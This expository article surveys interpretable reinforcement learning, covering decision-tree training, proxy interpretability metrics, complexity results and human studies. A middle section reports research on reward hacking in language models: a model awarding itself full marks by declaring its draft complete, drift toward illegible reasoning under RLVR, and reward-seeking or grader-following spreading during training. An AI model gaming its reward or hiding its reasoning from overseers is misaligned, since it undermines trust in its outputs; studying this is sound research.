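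Training that does not diverge can still produce different policies depending on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In experiments by Mania and colleagues, some humanoid robots with linear policies learned to hop on one leg and others to walk backwards, though only their seeds differed. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, one wrote like a loyal party member, and another gave itself high rewards by announcing that its draft was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the runs shared no outside standard for the reward. Runs with a fixed reward function would probably differ less.

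### Building a tree by asking questions

If networks make training hard to understand, training might be easier to understand when an agent learns a small decision tree from the start. In 2021, Topin and colleagues proposed the iterative bounding Markov decision process, which turns building such a tree into a reinforcement learning problem that existing algorithms can solve.

The agent's policy receives only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state, not the feature's value. At every time step, the agent either acts in the environment or tests whether some feature is at most a certain threshold. The result narrows the bounds. Once the agent acts in the environment, the bounds return to their widest values, because the state may have changed.

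Kohler and colleagues traced an episode of this kind in the grid world. The table below lists the bounds in order: lowest possible x, highest possible x, lowest possible y, highest possible y. The agent starts in the top left square, and ζ is the reward for asking a question.

| Time | Actual position, which the policy cannot see | Bounds | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
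| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | go right | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 2, 0, 2) | go down | 0 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0.5), the goal | (0, 2, 0, 2) | ask whether x ≤ 1 | ζ |

At time 0 the agent could be anywhere in the grid. The answer "yes" lowers the upper bound on x from 2 to 1, which leaves only the left column, and the agent goes right. At time 2 the answer is "no", so the lower bound rises from 0 to 1 and the agent goes down.

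A simple procedure converts such a policy into a tree. It starts from the widest bounds and looks up the policy's action. If the action is a question, the question becomes a node with two branches, one for each answer, and the procedure repeats with the narrower bounds on each branch. If the action is a move, it becomes a leaf. Here, the bounds (0, 2, 0, 2) lead to the question about x, (0, 1, 0, 2) to "right" and (1, 2, 0, 2) to "down", which gives the one-test tree.

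The reward ζ controls the size of the tree. Each question takes a time step, so an agent in the goal square that asks before every move earns the reward of 1 only every other time step. If ζ is too low, asking is not worthwhile, and if it is too high, the agent does better by asking forever. The following table shows the discounted return of four policies when ζ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, averaged over the four possible starting squares.

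| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always go right | 49.8 |
| Ask questions forever | 50.0 |
| One-test tree | 73.9 |
| Toss a coin between right and down, without asking | 98.3 |

Kohler and colleagues calculated that the one-test tree is the best deterministic policy when ζ is between 0 and 1. But the coin toss earns more, because it always reaches the goal eventually and spends no time on tests. An algorithm that can choose random policies therefore gains nothing by building the tree.

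### Why the training fails

The policy must not see the actual coordinates, because an agent that saw them could choose the right move without testing any of them. It must also choose the same action whenever the bounds are the same, since a tree has no memory of earlier steps. Kohler and colleagues showed that these requirements make the task equivalent to the known problem of learning a deterministic policy without memory in a partially observable Markov decision process, where the agent observes only part of the state. Topin and colleagues had not made this connection, which allows researchers to apply older results to the training of trees.

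Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard, even for someone who knows all of the environment's transitions and rewards, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The number of such policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. The grid world has six actions (four moves and two questions) and nine possible sets of bounds, so it has 6⁹, or about 10 million, policies. With ten thresholds for each coordinate instead of one, it would have 24 actions and 4,356 sets of bounds, and the number of policies would have about 6,000 digits.

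However, Littman's proof covers partially observable processes in general, and the special case of processes built from bounds could be easier. The proof also cannot explain failures in the grid world, where a computer could try all 10 million policies. A more direct explanation is that the agent cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions. If it is in the top right square with the widest bounds, always going down would earn 99, while the one-test tree earns 73.9 because it repeatedly stops to run its test. But the agent sees the same bounds in the top left square, where always going down leads to the bottom left corner and earns nothing.

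In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best in every state, so Q-learning can improve each table entry separately. When coordinates are hidden, there may be no such policy. The value of an observation also depends on how often the agent is in each square that produces it, which changes whenever the policy changes. Updating one entry can therefore change the correct values of all the others, much as in a neural network, even though the agent uses a table.

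To measure the effect, Kohler and colleagues trained agents with 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, using 100 seeds for each value, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. They tested three standard algorithms: Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, and a policy gradient method. They also tested an asymmetric version of each, which uses the hidden coordinates to estimate values during training but not in the finished policy.

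None of the six algorithms found the one-test tree often. With ζ at 0.5, Q-learning almost always produced a tree with no questions, such as "always go right". The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa did better than the standard ones, but still not well. When the team chose values of ζ outside this range, the algorithms reliably found the best policy, but that policy was trivial, either repeating one move or asking forever.

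Poor settings could have caused these failures, so the team also fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings and training tricks. For asymmetric Sarsa alone, they tested 768 combinations, with ten runs of a million steps each. Across its settings, Q-learning found the one-test tree in 3% of runs. It found the best policy in 50% of runs in the ordinary grid world, and also in 50% when the agent could ask questions but still saw its coordinates. These 50% figures are far below Q-learning's perfect record with standard settings because they include many bad settings. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that hiding the coordinates caused the failures, because adding questions did no harm when the agent could see them.

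A control experiment supports the same conclusion. The agent had to label four points with one of two colours, and the next point was random whatever the agent did. Hiding the features provably does no damage in this task, because the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process. The standard algorithms consistently found the best tree for 200 values of ζ. This shows that they can build trees by asking questions, but the control removes both the partial observability and the effect of the agent's actions on its future states. The comparison with visible coordinates is therefore better evidence about why the algorithms fail in the grid world.

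Kohler and colleagues also repeated Topin's cart-pole experiment. In the original, training on bounds and copying a neural network gave trees of similar quality, but in the repetition the trees copied from a network were better. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to overcome the partial observability and instead either distil networks into trees or train trees whose shape is fixed in advance.

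Anyone can simulate a one-test tree in seconds, but the training process that produces it can fail 97% of the time, for reasons that took a separate study to identify.

### Training a tree by policy gradient

The recommended alternative keeps the original environment, so nothing has to be hidden from the agent. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, SYMPOL. It starts with a full tree of a given depth and adjusts the feature and threshold of every question, and the action in every leaf, to increase the agent's reward.

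Standard neural network training makes small changes in the direction that improves the result. This does not work directly on a tree, because a small change usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. In the one-test tree, any threshold from 0.5 to just below 1.5 gives the same policy. At 1.5, the agent goes right instead of down throughout the right-hand column, and from the top row it no longer reaches the goal.

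SYMPOL gets around this by using two versions of each question. To choose an action, it feeds the difference between the feature and the threshold into a smooth curve and rounds the result to 0 or 1:

S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

In the right-hand column, the difference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the curve gives 0.62, which rounds to 1, so the agent takes the "no" branch. To update the threshold, the algorithm ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. It can then work out which way to move the threshold, even though a small move would not change the agent's behaviour.

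The finished policy is therefore an ordinary tree and needs no conversion. Earlier methods trained soft trees, which blend several branches, and then converted them into ordinary trees, often with a large loss of reward. But SYMPOL's updates follow the gradient of a function the agent never uses. Proofs about gradient descent assume that the gradient belongs to the function being improved, so they do not apply here. The method is a heuristic that works in experiments, which is also how Lipton described the training of deep networks.

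Training trees is also less stable than training networks. A change to the question at the top of a tree can send most states down different paths, and the agent then visits new states and collects different data. SYMPOL uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. A tree can overshoot this limit because changing one threshold can change the actions chosen in many states. Marton and colleagues therefore made the agent collect more experience between updates as training progressed, and averaged each update over more data.

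They also left one component opaque, a neural network that estimates the value of each state during training. These estimates determine which actions the tree should choose more often. The team reasoned that only the policy needs to be readable, since the agent does not use the value network after training. That is correct for simulatability, but it limits algorithmic transparency because the tree's final form depends partly on a network that nobody can read.

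SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average, roughly 25 of which are questions, whereas Marton and colleagues put VIPER's trees at around 1,000 nodes. They report that SYMPOL performed better than other tree-based methods and, in most environments, about as well as methods with no limit on complexity. DTPO, which Vos and Verwer published in the same year, also trains trees by policy gradient. Kohler and colleagues classify both as methods that fix the tree's shape before training. If the shape is too large, someone has to prune the tree afterwards, and if it is too small, the tree may not be able to represent a good policy.

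Distillation fits a tree to examples from a network whose training is not transparent, but the fitting itself usually is. The usual algorithms for fitting trees are greedy, meaning that they choose each question separately and never revise it, so a person can follow how they reached each choice. Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that this often gives a worse tree than adjusting all questions together. None of these methods yet combines a readable policy, a high reward and a proof of convergence, except in problems small enough for exact methods.

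### Regularities in the training of language models

A language model has billions of weights, and its training has no proof of convergence either. Some researchers have instead looked for laws that describe how the model changes during training. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from a rank-1 part of the change in the weights. The weights form large tables of numbers, and in a rank-1 table every row is a multiple of the same row. Describing such a table with 4,096 rows and columns takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank-1 part also grows along a nearly straight line, so the researchers could extend the line from an early stage of training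 to predict the final weights. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and preserved more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The pattern held for 13 language models and 10 training algorithms.

This makes the course of training more predictable. A developer could forecast the weights and a test score, but would not learn from them whether the model had started to cheat or flatter its users.

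Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sometimes write their reasoning in strange or apparently nonsensical language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that RLVR places no limit on this drift, whereas supervised training on example texts does. The difference makes sense, because a program that checks only the answer gives the same reward for clear reasoning as for gibberish that leads to the same answer. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model had to learn reasoning that could not be drawn out of it before training. Koller also proved that restricting the drift restricts the expected reward. We therefore know that this training procedure does not protect the readability of the model's reasoning.

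Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that raise or lower how often a trait appears. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about what training encourages with quantities that researchers can test, and to find the causes of harmful traits early enough to remove them.

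The basic idea of selection is easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task show a certain trait and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. If each update multiplies the frequency of every kind of attempt by its reward and rescales the total to 100%, the trait's share after one update is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 15%

After ten updates it is 92%. Nobody has to intend this, and the reward function need not mention the trait.

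*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking, or reasoning about what will earn reward, more likely to emerge. A simplified case suggests why. An ordinary attempt earns 0.5, a trick that works in only one environment earns 0.8 there, and guessing what the grader will reward earns 0.65 everywhere. Relative to ordinary attempts, each update makes the trick 1.6 times as common in its own environment and guessing 1.3 times as common in every environment. After 20 updates in a single environment, the trick has grown by a factor of about 12,000 and guessing by a factor of only 190. If the 20 updates come from 20 different environments, guessing still grows by a factor of 190, but each trick gets only one update and grows by a factor of 1.6.

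In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The variety required, plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

Accounts of this kind can explain why a trait spreads, but researchers have to think of the trait and find a way to measure it. They also don't yet know how far findings from one training run apply to another. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 followed its grader much more than an early one did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The two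 models differ in size, training tasks and much else. To predict which of them a new model will resemble, a developer would have to know how often the new model already reasons about its grader and how much extra reward that reasoning earns in each environment.

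## How can the interpretability of two policies be measured without asking people?

Tests with people are expensive, and they are harder to arrange for policies than for classifiers. To judge a program that plays a strategy game, for example, a participant has to understand both the game and the code. Most researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which a computer can calculate, to compare policies. A proxy is useful if it ranks policies in the same order as how well people understand them. But proxies often disagree, and when they do, which of two policies counts as more interpretable depends on the metric chosen.

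### Counting nodes and rules

The size of a decision tree is a common proxy for its interpretability. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin et al., 2019) takes size into account during training, using an algorithm that enlarges the tree only when it estimates that the policy's discounted future reward will rise enough. Bastani et al. and Marton et al. also reported the number of nodes in their trees.

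The number of nodes in a decision tree is a poor measure of the effort needed to choose one action, because each input follows only one path through the tree, as in the half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues. Node counts also can't be used to compare a tree with a linear policy, which has no nodes.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) avoids the first problem by reporting both the number of rules and the average number of conditions checked per decision. On the Atari game Seaquest, an earlier rule-based agent called NUDGE has 16 rules with 46 conditions and checks an average of 23.56 conditions per decision. Two versions of the new agent, NEXUS, have two and four rules and check an average of 2.5 and 3 conditions per decision, respectively.

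However, NUDGE's rules choose an action, while NEXUS's rules only choose a skill, and a neural network then chooses the action. The figures for NEXUS exclude these networks, as the paper states. A person who followed the three checks would know which skill was active but could not work out the next move. The counts are a fair measure of NEXUS's rules, but they do not show that the whole policy is easier to simulate than NUDGE.

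### Verification time

Another proxy is the time a computer needs to prove a property of a policy, such as that it never loses a game of Pong. This proxy can be used to compare trees with networks, but it also depends on the environment and the property being proved. For example, a person can read a two-question decision tree for cart-pole in seconds. To prove that the tree keeps the pole up for 200 steps, a computer also has to follow the equations of motion, which takes far more work. Simpler physics would make the proof faster without making the tree easier to read.

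### Can a language model explain the program?

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, measured whether a language model could explain a program well enough for another copy of the model to rebuild it. GPT-4 first describes the program in ordinary language. A second copy, which sees the description but not the program, writes a new one. The score, called LINT, is the average similarity B between the behaviour of each of n programs π and its reconstruction π′:

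LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, π′)

The description has to be general. Otherwise the first copy could list every weight in a neural network, and the second could rebuild the network from a description that explained nothing. Bashir and colleagues therefore told the model not to go through the code line by line or use programming jargon, and a third copy checked for jargon. They made five reconstructions of each program and kept the best.

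The first test used ten small tasks, such as sorting a list. Each task had an ordinary program and one that had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs and none of the contest winners. In one pair, the ordinary program has 13 lines and the unreadable one has four, so a metric based on length would have wrongly rated the unreadable one as more interpretable.

The next test used 20 policies that a search algorithm had written for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources, train units and fight. Bashir and colleagues made the policies harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on behaviour. The table shows how often the reconstruction chose the same action as the original and how often its matches had the same result.

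| Program | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| For comparison: another program picked at random from the 20 | 73.3% | 61.5% |

When a program contained 23 useless lines, GPT-4's explanation of it was no more helpful than picking another program at random. So the LINT score responds to something that makes code harder to understand. But counting lines would have produced the same ranking in this test, because the harder versions were also longer. The contest programs are better evidence that LINT detects something a line count does not.

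Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from a program. It may also perform poorly with an unusual programming language that the intended readers know well. The score depends on which model researchers use. A model much stronger than GPT-4 might rebuild the contest-winning programs too, which would raise their scores even though people would find them just as hard to read.

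### A formula fitted to people's answers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) surveyed people once and turned the answers into a formula for interpretability that others can apply without a survey. Each of the 334 respondents answered four questions about simulatability and four about decomposability, all based on randomly generated mathematical formulas. Each question had four possible answers.

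One simulatability question gave the formula

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

and asked which number was closest to its output when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The top is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, so the answer is −41. A decomposability question asked how 5√sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. For x above 0 the sine is negative and has no square root, so the right answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined.

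Respondents also rated their confidence. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and grouped the formulas by four simple counts. This left 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the formula's length, counting every variable, constant and operation; n₁ is the number of operations; n₂ is the number of those that go beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots; and n₃ is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another, as in the root of a sine. The kind of operation matters far more than the length. Adding a sine lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if it sits directly inside a root, whereas an extra plus sign lowers it by only 0.7.

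The model accounts for about half of the variation in the data. Virgolin and colleagues pooled the simulatability and decomposability questions, so the model cannot be used to distinguish a simulatable formula from a decomposable one. Their decomposability questions were also narrower than Lipton's definition. Respondents were asked how the output changes with one variable, but the variables had names like x₁ and represented nothing, so the survey could not measure whether inputs have an intuitive meaning.

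Custode and Iacca (2020), in *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, applied the formula to policies. They reversed the signs and changed the constant, so that a higher score means a more complex policy:

M = −0.2 + 0.2ℓ + 0.5n₁ + 3.4n₂ + 4.5n₃

In the cart-pole trees, each question about a single variable adds 17.8 points to M. For ordinary trees, M is therefore the number of questions multiplied by 17.8, so the survey adds no information beyond a node count.

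The metric becomes more interesting when it compares different kinds of question. One of their cart-pole trees moves left if the pole's angular velocity is below 0.074 and its angle is below 0.022, and otherwise right. It has two questions and scores 35.6. Another tree has only one question, which combines all four inputs, and moves right if

−0.274x − 0.543v − 0.904θ − 0.559ω < −0.169

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The question adds the usual 17.8 points, plus 2.8 for 14 extra symbols and 3.5 for the seven of them that are operations. The total is 24.1, so this tree is the more interpretable of the two policies according to M.

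Custode and Iacca reach the opposite conclusion, calling the two-question tree extremely easy to interpret and the weighted sum a bit harder. For the weighted sum, they had to rearrange the inequality and try different constants before they found that −0.169 determines where the cart comes to rest, about 0.6 metres from the centre. They noticed the same conflict in MountainCar, where the metric rates a policy made of two curved boundaries (54.7) as more interpretable than their best tree (106.8), although they thought the curves might be harder to interpret. They attribute the conflict to the metric being designed for formulas. The survey included no decision trees, so its weights are a guess when applied to them.

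A low complexity score also doesn't show that a policy works. Custode and Iacca list a MountainCar policy with a complexity of 0 that always takes the same action and never gets the car out of the valley.

### Running time and size

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues looked for metrics that could compare any two policies, whatever their form. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies from 15 classes: linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine more than one input) and small neural networks, most of them in several sizes.

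One way to measure the interpretability of two policies without asking people is to rewrite each as a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another, then measure the program's size in bytes and the time it takes to choose an action. These metrics match Lipton's subtypes of simulatability: bytes represent the size of the whole model, and time represents the computation needed for one output.

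Rewriting is necessary because programmers usually express a network's layer as a single matrix operation:

```
hidden = relu(W @ state + b)
```

This line is equally short for two inputs and for 2,000, and special software carries out many of the multiplications at once. A tree has to go through its questions in order. If researchers timed the two as they stood, they would be comparing software libraries as much as policies, and a large network could appear almost as simple as a small tree. In the rewritten program, every weight appears in the text and every multiplication takes its own time:

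```
h1 = max(0, 0.31 * x1 - 1.20 * x2 + 0.05)
h2 = max(0, 0.87 * x1 + 0.44 * x2 - 0.62)
```

This is closer to what a person does with pen and paper. It makes networks slower and longer but hardly changes a tree, because a tree is already a series of if-statements.

On these metrics, trees do better on time, but small networks can do better on size. To see why, suppose an agent has eight inputs and four actions, as in LunarLander. The table compares a balanced tree with 64 leaves, a linear policy, and a network with two hidden layers of two units each.

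| Policy | Operations for one action | Contents of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 64 leaves | 6 comparisons | 63 questions and 64 actions |
| Linear policy | 32 multiplications, 32 additions, 3 comparisons | 36 numbers |
| Small network | 28 multiplications, 28 additions, 7 comparisons | 36 numbers |

The tree needs about a tenth of the operations of either alternative, because it skips 57 of its 63 tests. But all 63 are in the program, and each contains an input and a threshold. The network uses all 36 of its numbers for every action, so it is slow for its size. The tree is better for checking a single decision. The network leaves less to read for someone going through the entire policy, although reading its numbers is far from enough to understand them.

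The number of inputs matters more for predicting time than for predicting size. When Kohler and colleagues calculated how much various properties of an environment contribute to predicting each metric, the dimension of the state (the number of values in it) had a weight of 80.87 for time and 35.52 for size. A strong effect on time is expected for linear policies and networks, because they use every input at every step. With the 180 inputs of object-centric Seaquest and the game's 18 actions, a linear policy needs 3,240 multiplications to choose each action, about a hundred times as many as in the table. A balanced tree with 64 leaves still needs six comparisons.

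### How hard is it to answer questions about a policy?

Running time measures the work of calculating an action, but explaining why the policy chose that action can take much more work. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about why a model gave a particular output. It studies classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, which have the same form as a policy with two actions.

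Suppose the coffee robot stays inside if it is raining and it has no umbrella, and otherwise goes out. It is raining, the robot has no umbrella and its owner has no coffee, so the robot stays. Barceló and colleagues consider questions like these:

- What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? One variable is enough, either the rain or the umbrella.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? Rain and no umbrella, whatever the owner has.
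- If only the rain is known, in how many cases does the robot go out? Two of four, namely those in which it has an umbrella.

These are easy with three variables. The following table shows how the difficulty changes as models grow. "Efficient" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method exists for the entries marked "hard".

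| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | efficient | efficient | hard |
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | hard | efficient | harder still |
| Whether a given set of facts is sufficient | efficient | efficient | hard |
| Number of cases | efficient | hard | hard |

Networks are never easier to analyze than trees or linear models, which supports the usual belief that they are less interpretable. Neither trees nor linear models are easier in general. The decisive facts are easy to find in a linear model, because one can rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the sum. Counting cases is easy in a tree, because one can add up the leaves, but harder in a linear model, because many different combinations of inputs can reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues also show that an efficient method can approximate this count for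 linear models but not for networks, which narrows the gap between linear models and trees.

Under a further assumption from complexity theory, finding the smallest change is also strictly harder for a class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with six layers.

These results describe how the worst cases grow, so they apply to classes of models and do not score a particular policy. By this standard, a tree with a million nodes belongs to a more interpretable class than a network with 19 parameters, the kind of judgement Lipton warned against. The analysis also covers only single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends it to questions about a model's overall logic and notes that local and global interpretability do not always occur together. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion is the right one, because most definitions of interpretability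 refer to people.

*Interpretable MARL Pettingzoo*, which trains teams of agents with decision trees, measures interpretability by computational complexity, on the assumption that less complex models are easier to interpret. It mentions the survey-based formula of Virgolin and colleagues but does not use it.

### What does interpretability cost in reward?

Custode and Iacca describe the trade-off between a policy's reward and its readability as widely accepted but unproved. With a proxy metric, researchers can look for this trade-off by plotting reward against complexity.

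If decision-tree depth is accepted as a proxy for interpretability, there is provably no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in mazes with rectangular obstacles. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ) can always represent an optimal policy for a maze with k such obstacles in d dimensions. In two or three dimensions, the depth therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

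The proof for two dimensions starts by extending the edges of every obstacle into lines across the maze and drawing two more lines through the goal. The points where these lines cross are called corners. Mansour and colleagues show that there is always a shortest route to the goal that goes first to a nearby corner and then from corner to corner. A computer can work out the best route between corners in advance. The tree only has to identify which lines the agent is between, and then which of at most four surrounding corners gives the shortest total route.

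With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 vertical and 201 horizontal lines. Each question halves the remaining lines, so a person can find the agent's column in eight questions and its row in another eight. Three more questions determine the corner. After at most 19 questions, the person knows where to go, and the route is optimal.

But the 201 lines in each direction cross at 40,401 corners, and the construction gives each corner its own leaf. Some of these leaves could probably be merged, but nobody could read the whole tree in its current form. Mansour and colleagues define a policy's complexity as the depth of its tree, which is close to Kohler's time metric, but the same policy would look very complex if measured in bytes. The theorem shows that an optimal policy can be easy to follow for one decision, but not whether it can be easy to understand as a whole.

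The term 2ᵈ also matters beyond two or three dimensions, since with ten dimensions it is 1,024. Mansour and colleagues extend the result to agents that sometimes fail to move, as long as the chance of failure is the same everywhere. They leave other kinds of noise and other tasks as open problems.

Most tasks have no such theorem, and the evidence comes from experiments. In LunarLander, Custode and Iacca compared their trees with published results:

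| Policy | Average reward | Complexity M |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 278 | 518,153 |
| Their best tree | 272 | 118.9 |
| Their simplest tree | 262 | 86.9 |
| Network without hidden layers | 259 | 77.6 |
| List of single-variable questions | −78 | 89.0 |

Reducing the complexity by a factor of more than 4,000 lowered performance by only six points, although the results come from different teams and may not be strictly comparable. The complexity score understates how complicated the best tree is, because each of its four questions uses a weighted sum of all eight inputs, for a total of 32 weights. Custode and Iacca found no satisfactory tree whose questions use one variable each. If only such trees count as readable, interpretability required a much larger loss of performance.

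A short test can also hide the performance lost by choosing a more readable policy. In cart-pole, several trees of both kinds had perfect scores over the standard 500 steps. Custode and Iacca then let the trees run for up to 10,000 steps. Eight of the ten trees with weighted sums kept the pole up every time, while the averages for single-variable trees ranged from 689 to 5,846 steps. The single-variable trees had questions that were easier to read but gave less stable control, a difference the standard test did not show.

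Kohler and colleagues found no class of policies with the best trade-off in every environment, and more interpretable policies sometimes earned more reward. Results depended heavily on the task. A 127-node tree played Atari Pong almost perfectly, but none of the distilled policies reached the required score in Seaquest. An interpretable policy may still work in Seaquest, since the distillation may have failed or a class outside the 15 may do better. Mansour and colleagues point out that, for games in general, a good interpretable policy may exist that no one has found yet.

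Researchers who choose a policy's size in advance accept an unknown loss of performance. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains programs to schedule jobs, proves that deeper programs allow stronger policies, but limits its programs to a depth of four because people find large ones hard to understand.

### Tracing the trade-off by pruning

Ringer and Tokic measured the trade-off more finely by shrinking trees and recording the reward after each step, with the number of leaves as their metric. In most environments, their method of removing rarely visited nodes gave better results than two simpler methods, one that limits the tree's depth and one that removes questions where one action already dominates.

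After each cut, the method compares the new tree's reward with the previous tree's, so small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose the original tree has a reward of 236.5, each cut may lose up to 10% of that, and the reward must never fall below half of it. The first cut must then leave a reward of at least 212.9. If it leaves exactly that, the second cut may lower the reward to 189.2, and so on until it reaches the minimum of 118.3.

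In most environments, reward fell gradually as pruning removed leaves, then dropped sharply. The best place to stop is just before the sharp drop, and where that drop occurs depends on the environment. In a few cases, such as Acrobot (a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing upwards), pruning temporarily raised the reward, sometimes above its original level. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the removed branches had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

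Part of this improvement could be luck. In the continuous landing task, the tree with 32 leaves averaged 206.4, while those with 33 and 31 leaves averaged 194.1 and 168.2. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. Testing many sizes and keeping the best result tends to select a tree whose test went unusually well. A second test on new episodes would correct for this.

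Leaf counts can make a tree seem more complex than it is, because neighbouring leaves may contain the same action. Ringer and Tokic merge such leaves, which lowers the count without changing any decisions. Leaf counts should be compared only after this merging. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that they did not test leaf count with people, and that a larger tree could be more readable than a smaller one if its inputs are clearer.

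### What time and size leave out

Kohler's metrics share that last problem, because neither measures whether the inputs mean anything. Three comparisons take as long in the LunarLander tree of Qian and colleagues, which has named inputs, as in their Ms. Pac-Man tree, which has unnamed ones. Meaningful names even worsen the size metric, because they usually take up more bytes. Replacing "vertical_velocity" with "x4" in a program that tests it 63 times would make the program 945 bytes shorter but harder to read.

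The metrics also start from whatever inputs the policy receives. If a neural network first turns an image into a list of objects, measuring only the tree that uses the list makes the agent look far simpler than it is. Including the network avoids this, but then almost every agent that works from images would get a poor score, which is the problem Glanois and colleagues saw in judging whole agents.

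Run time is also an imperfect measure of human effort. A plain Python program takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, but a person can see at a glance that 0.62 is less than 0.75 and needs a calculator or some patience to work out 0.62 × 0.75. Run time therefore makes linear policies and networks look easier for people than they are. Weighting each operation based on how long it takes people could correct for this, much as Virgolin and colleagues did for formulas.

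Kohler and colleagues support their method by showing that its conclusions are similar to those of user studies, in which people generally found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. This is weak validation. The studies concerned classifiers, which make one decision at a time, so they don't show whether people can foresee an agent's behaviour over an episode. Also, almost any metric that counts operations will rank a small tree above a network, because the tree uses only one of its paths. Agreement on this comparison therefore doesn't show that the metric is right when two trees differ slightly, or when time and size give different rankings.

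Some later papers treat the question as more settled than it is. Ringer and Tokic write that studies with people have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but they cite only a position paper on classification models and Lipton's conceptual paper. Qian and colleagues cite Kohler and colleagues as the source of their protocol for testing people, although Kohler and colleagues designed their method to work without human participants.

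A more demanding test would use pairs of policies that the metrics rank in opposite orders, such as the 64-leaf tree and the network with 36 numbers. If people predicted single actions better with the tree but described the overall behaviour better with the network, the result would support both metrics. If they did better with the tree on both tasks, size in bytes would be a poor proxy for how well people understand a whole policy.

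## What do experiments with people show?

Simulatability depends on what a person can do, so the most direct way to measure it is to test it with people. In a typical experiment, participants see a state and predict the agent's next action. The researchers record how many predictions are correct and how long each one takes.

The result depends on what else participants can see. For example, the cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues moves the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise moves it right. Someone who has this rule on the page can work out that the cart will go left when the angle is 0.01 and the angular velocity is −0.3. Predicting the move from the rule tests simulatability in Lipton's sense. Someone who has only watched the cart, perhaps with explanations of a few earlier moves, has to rely on a mental model,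 their own idea of how the agent works. People can have a good mental model of a network even if nobody could follow its calculations.

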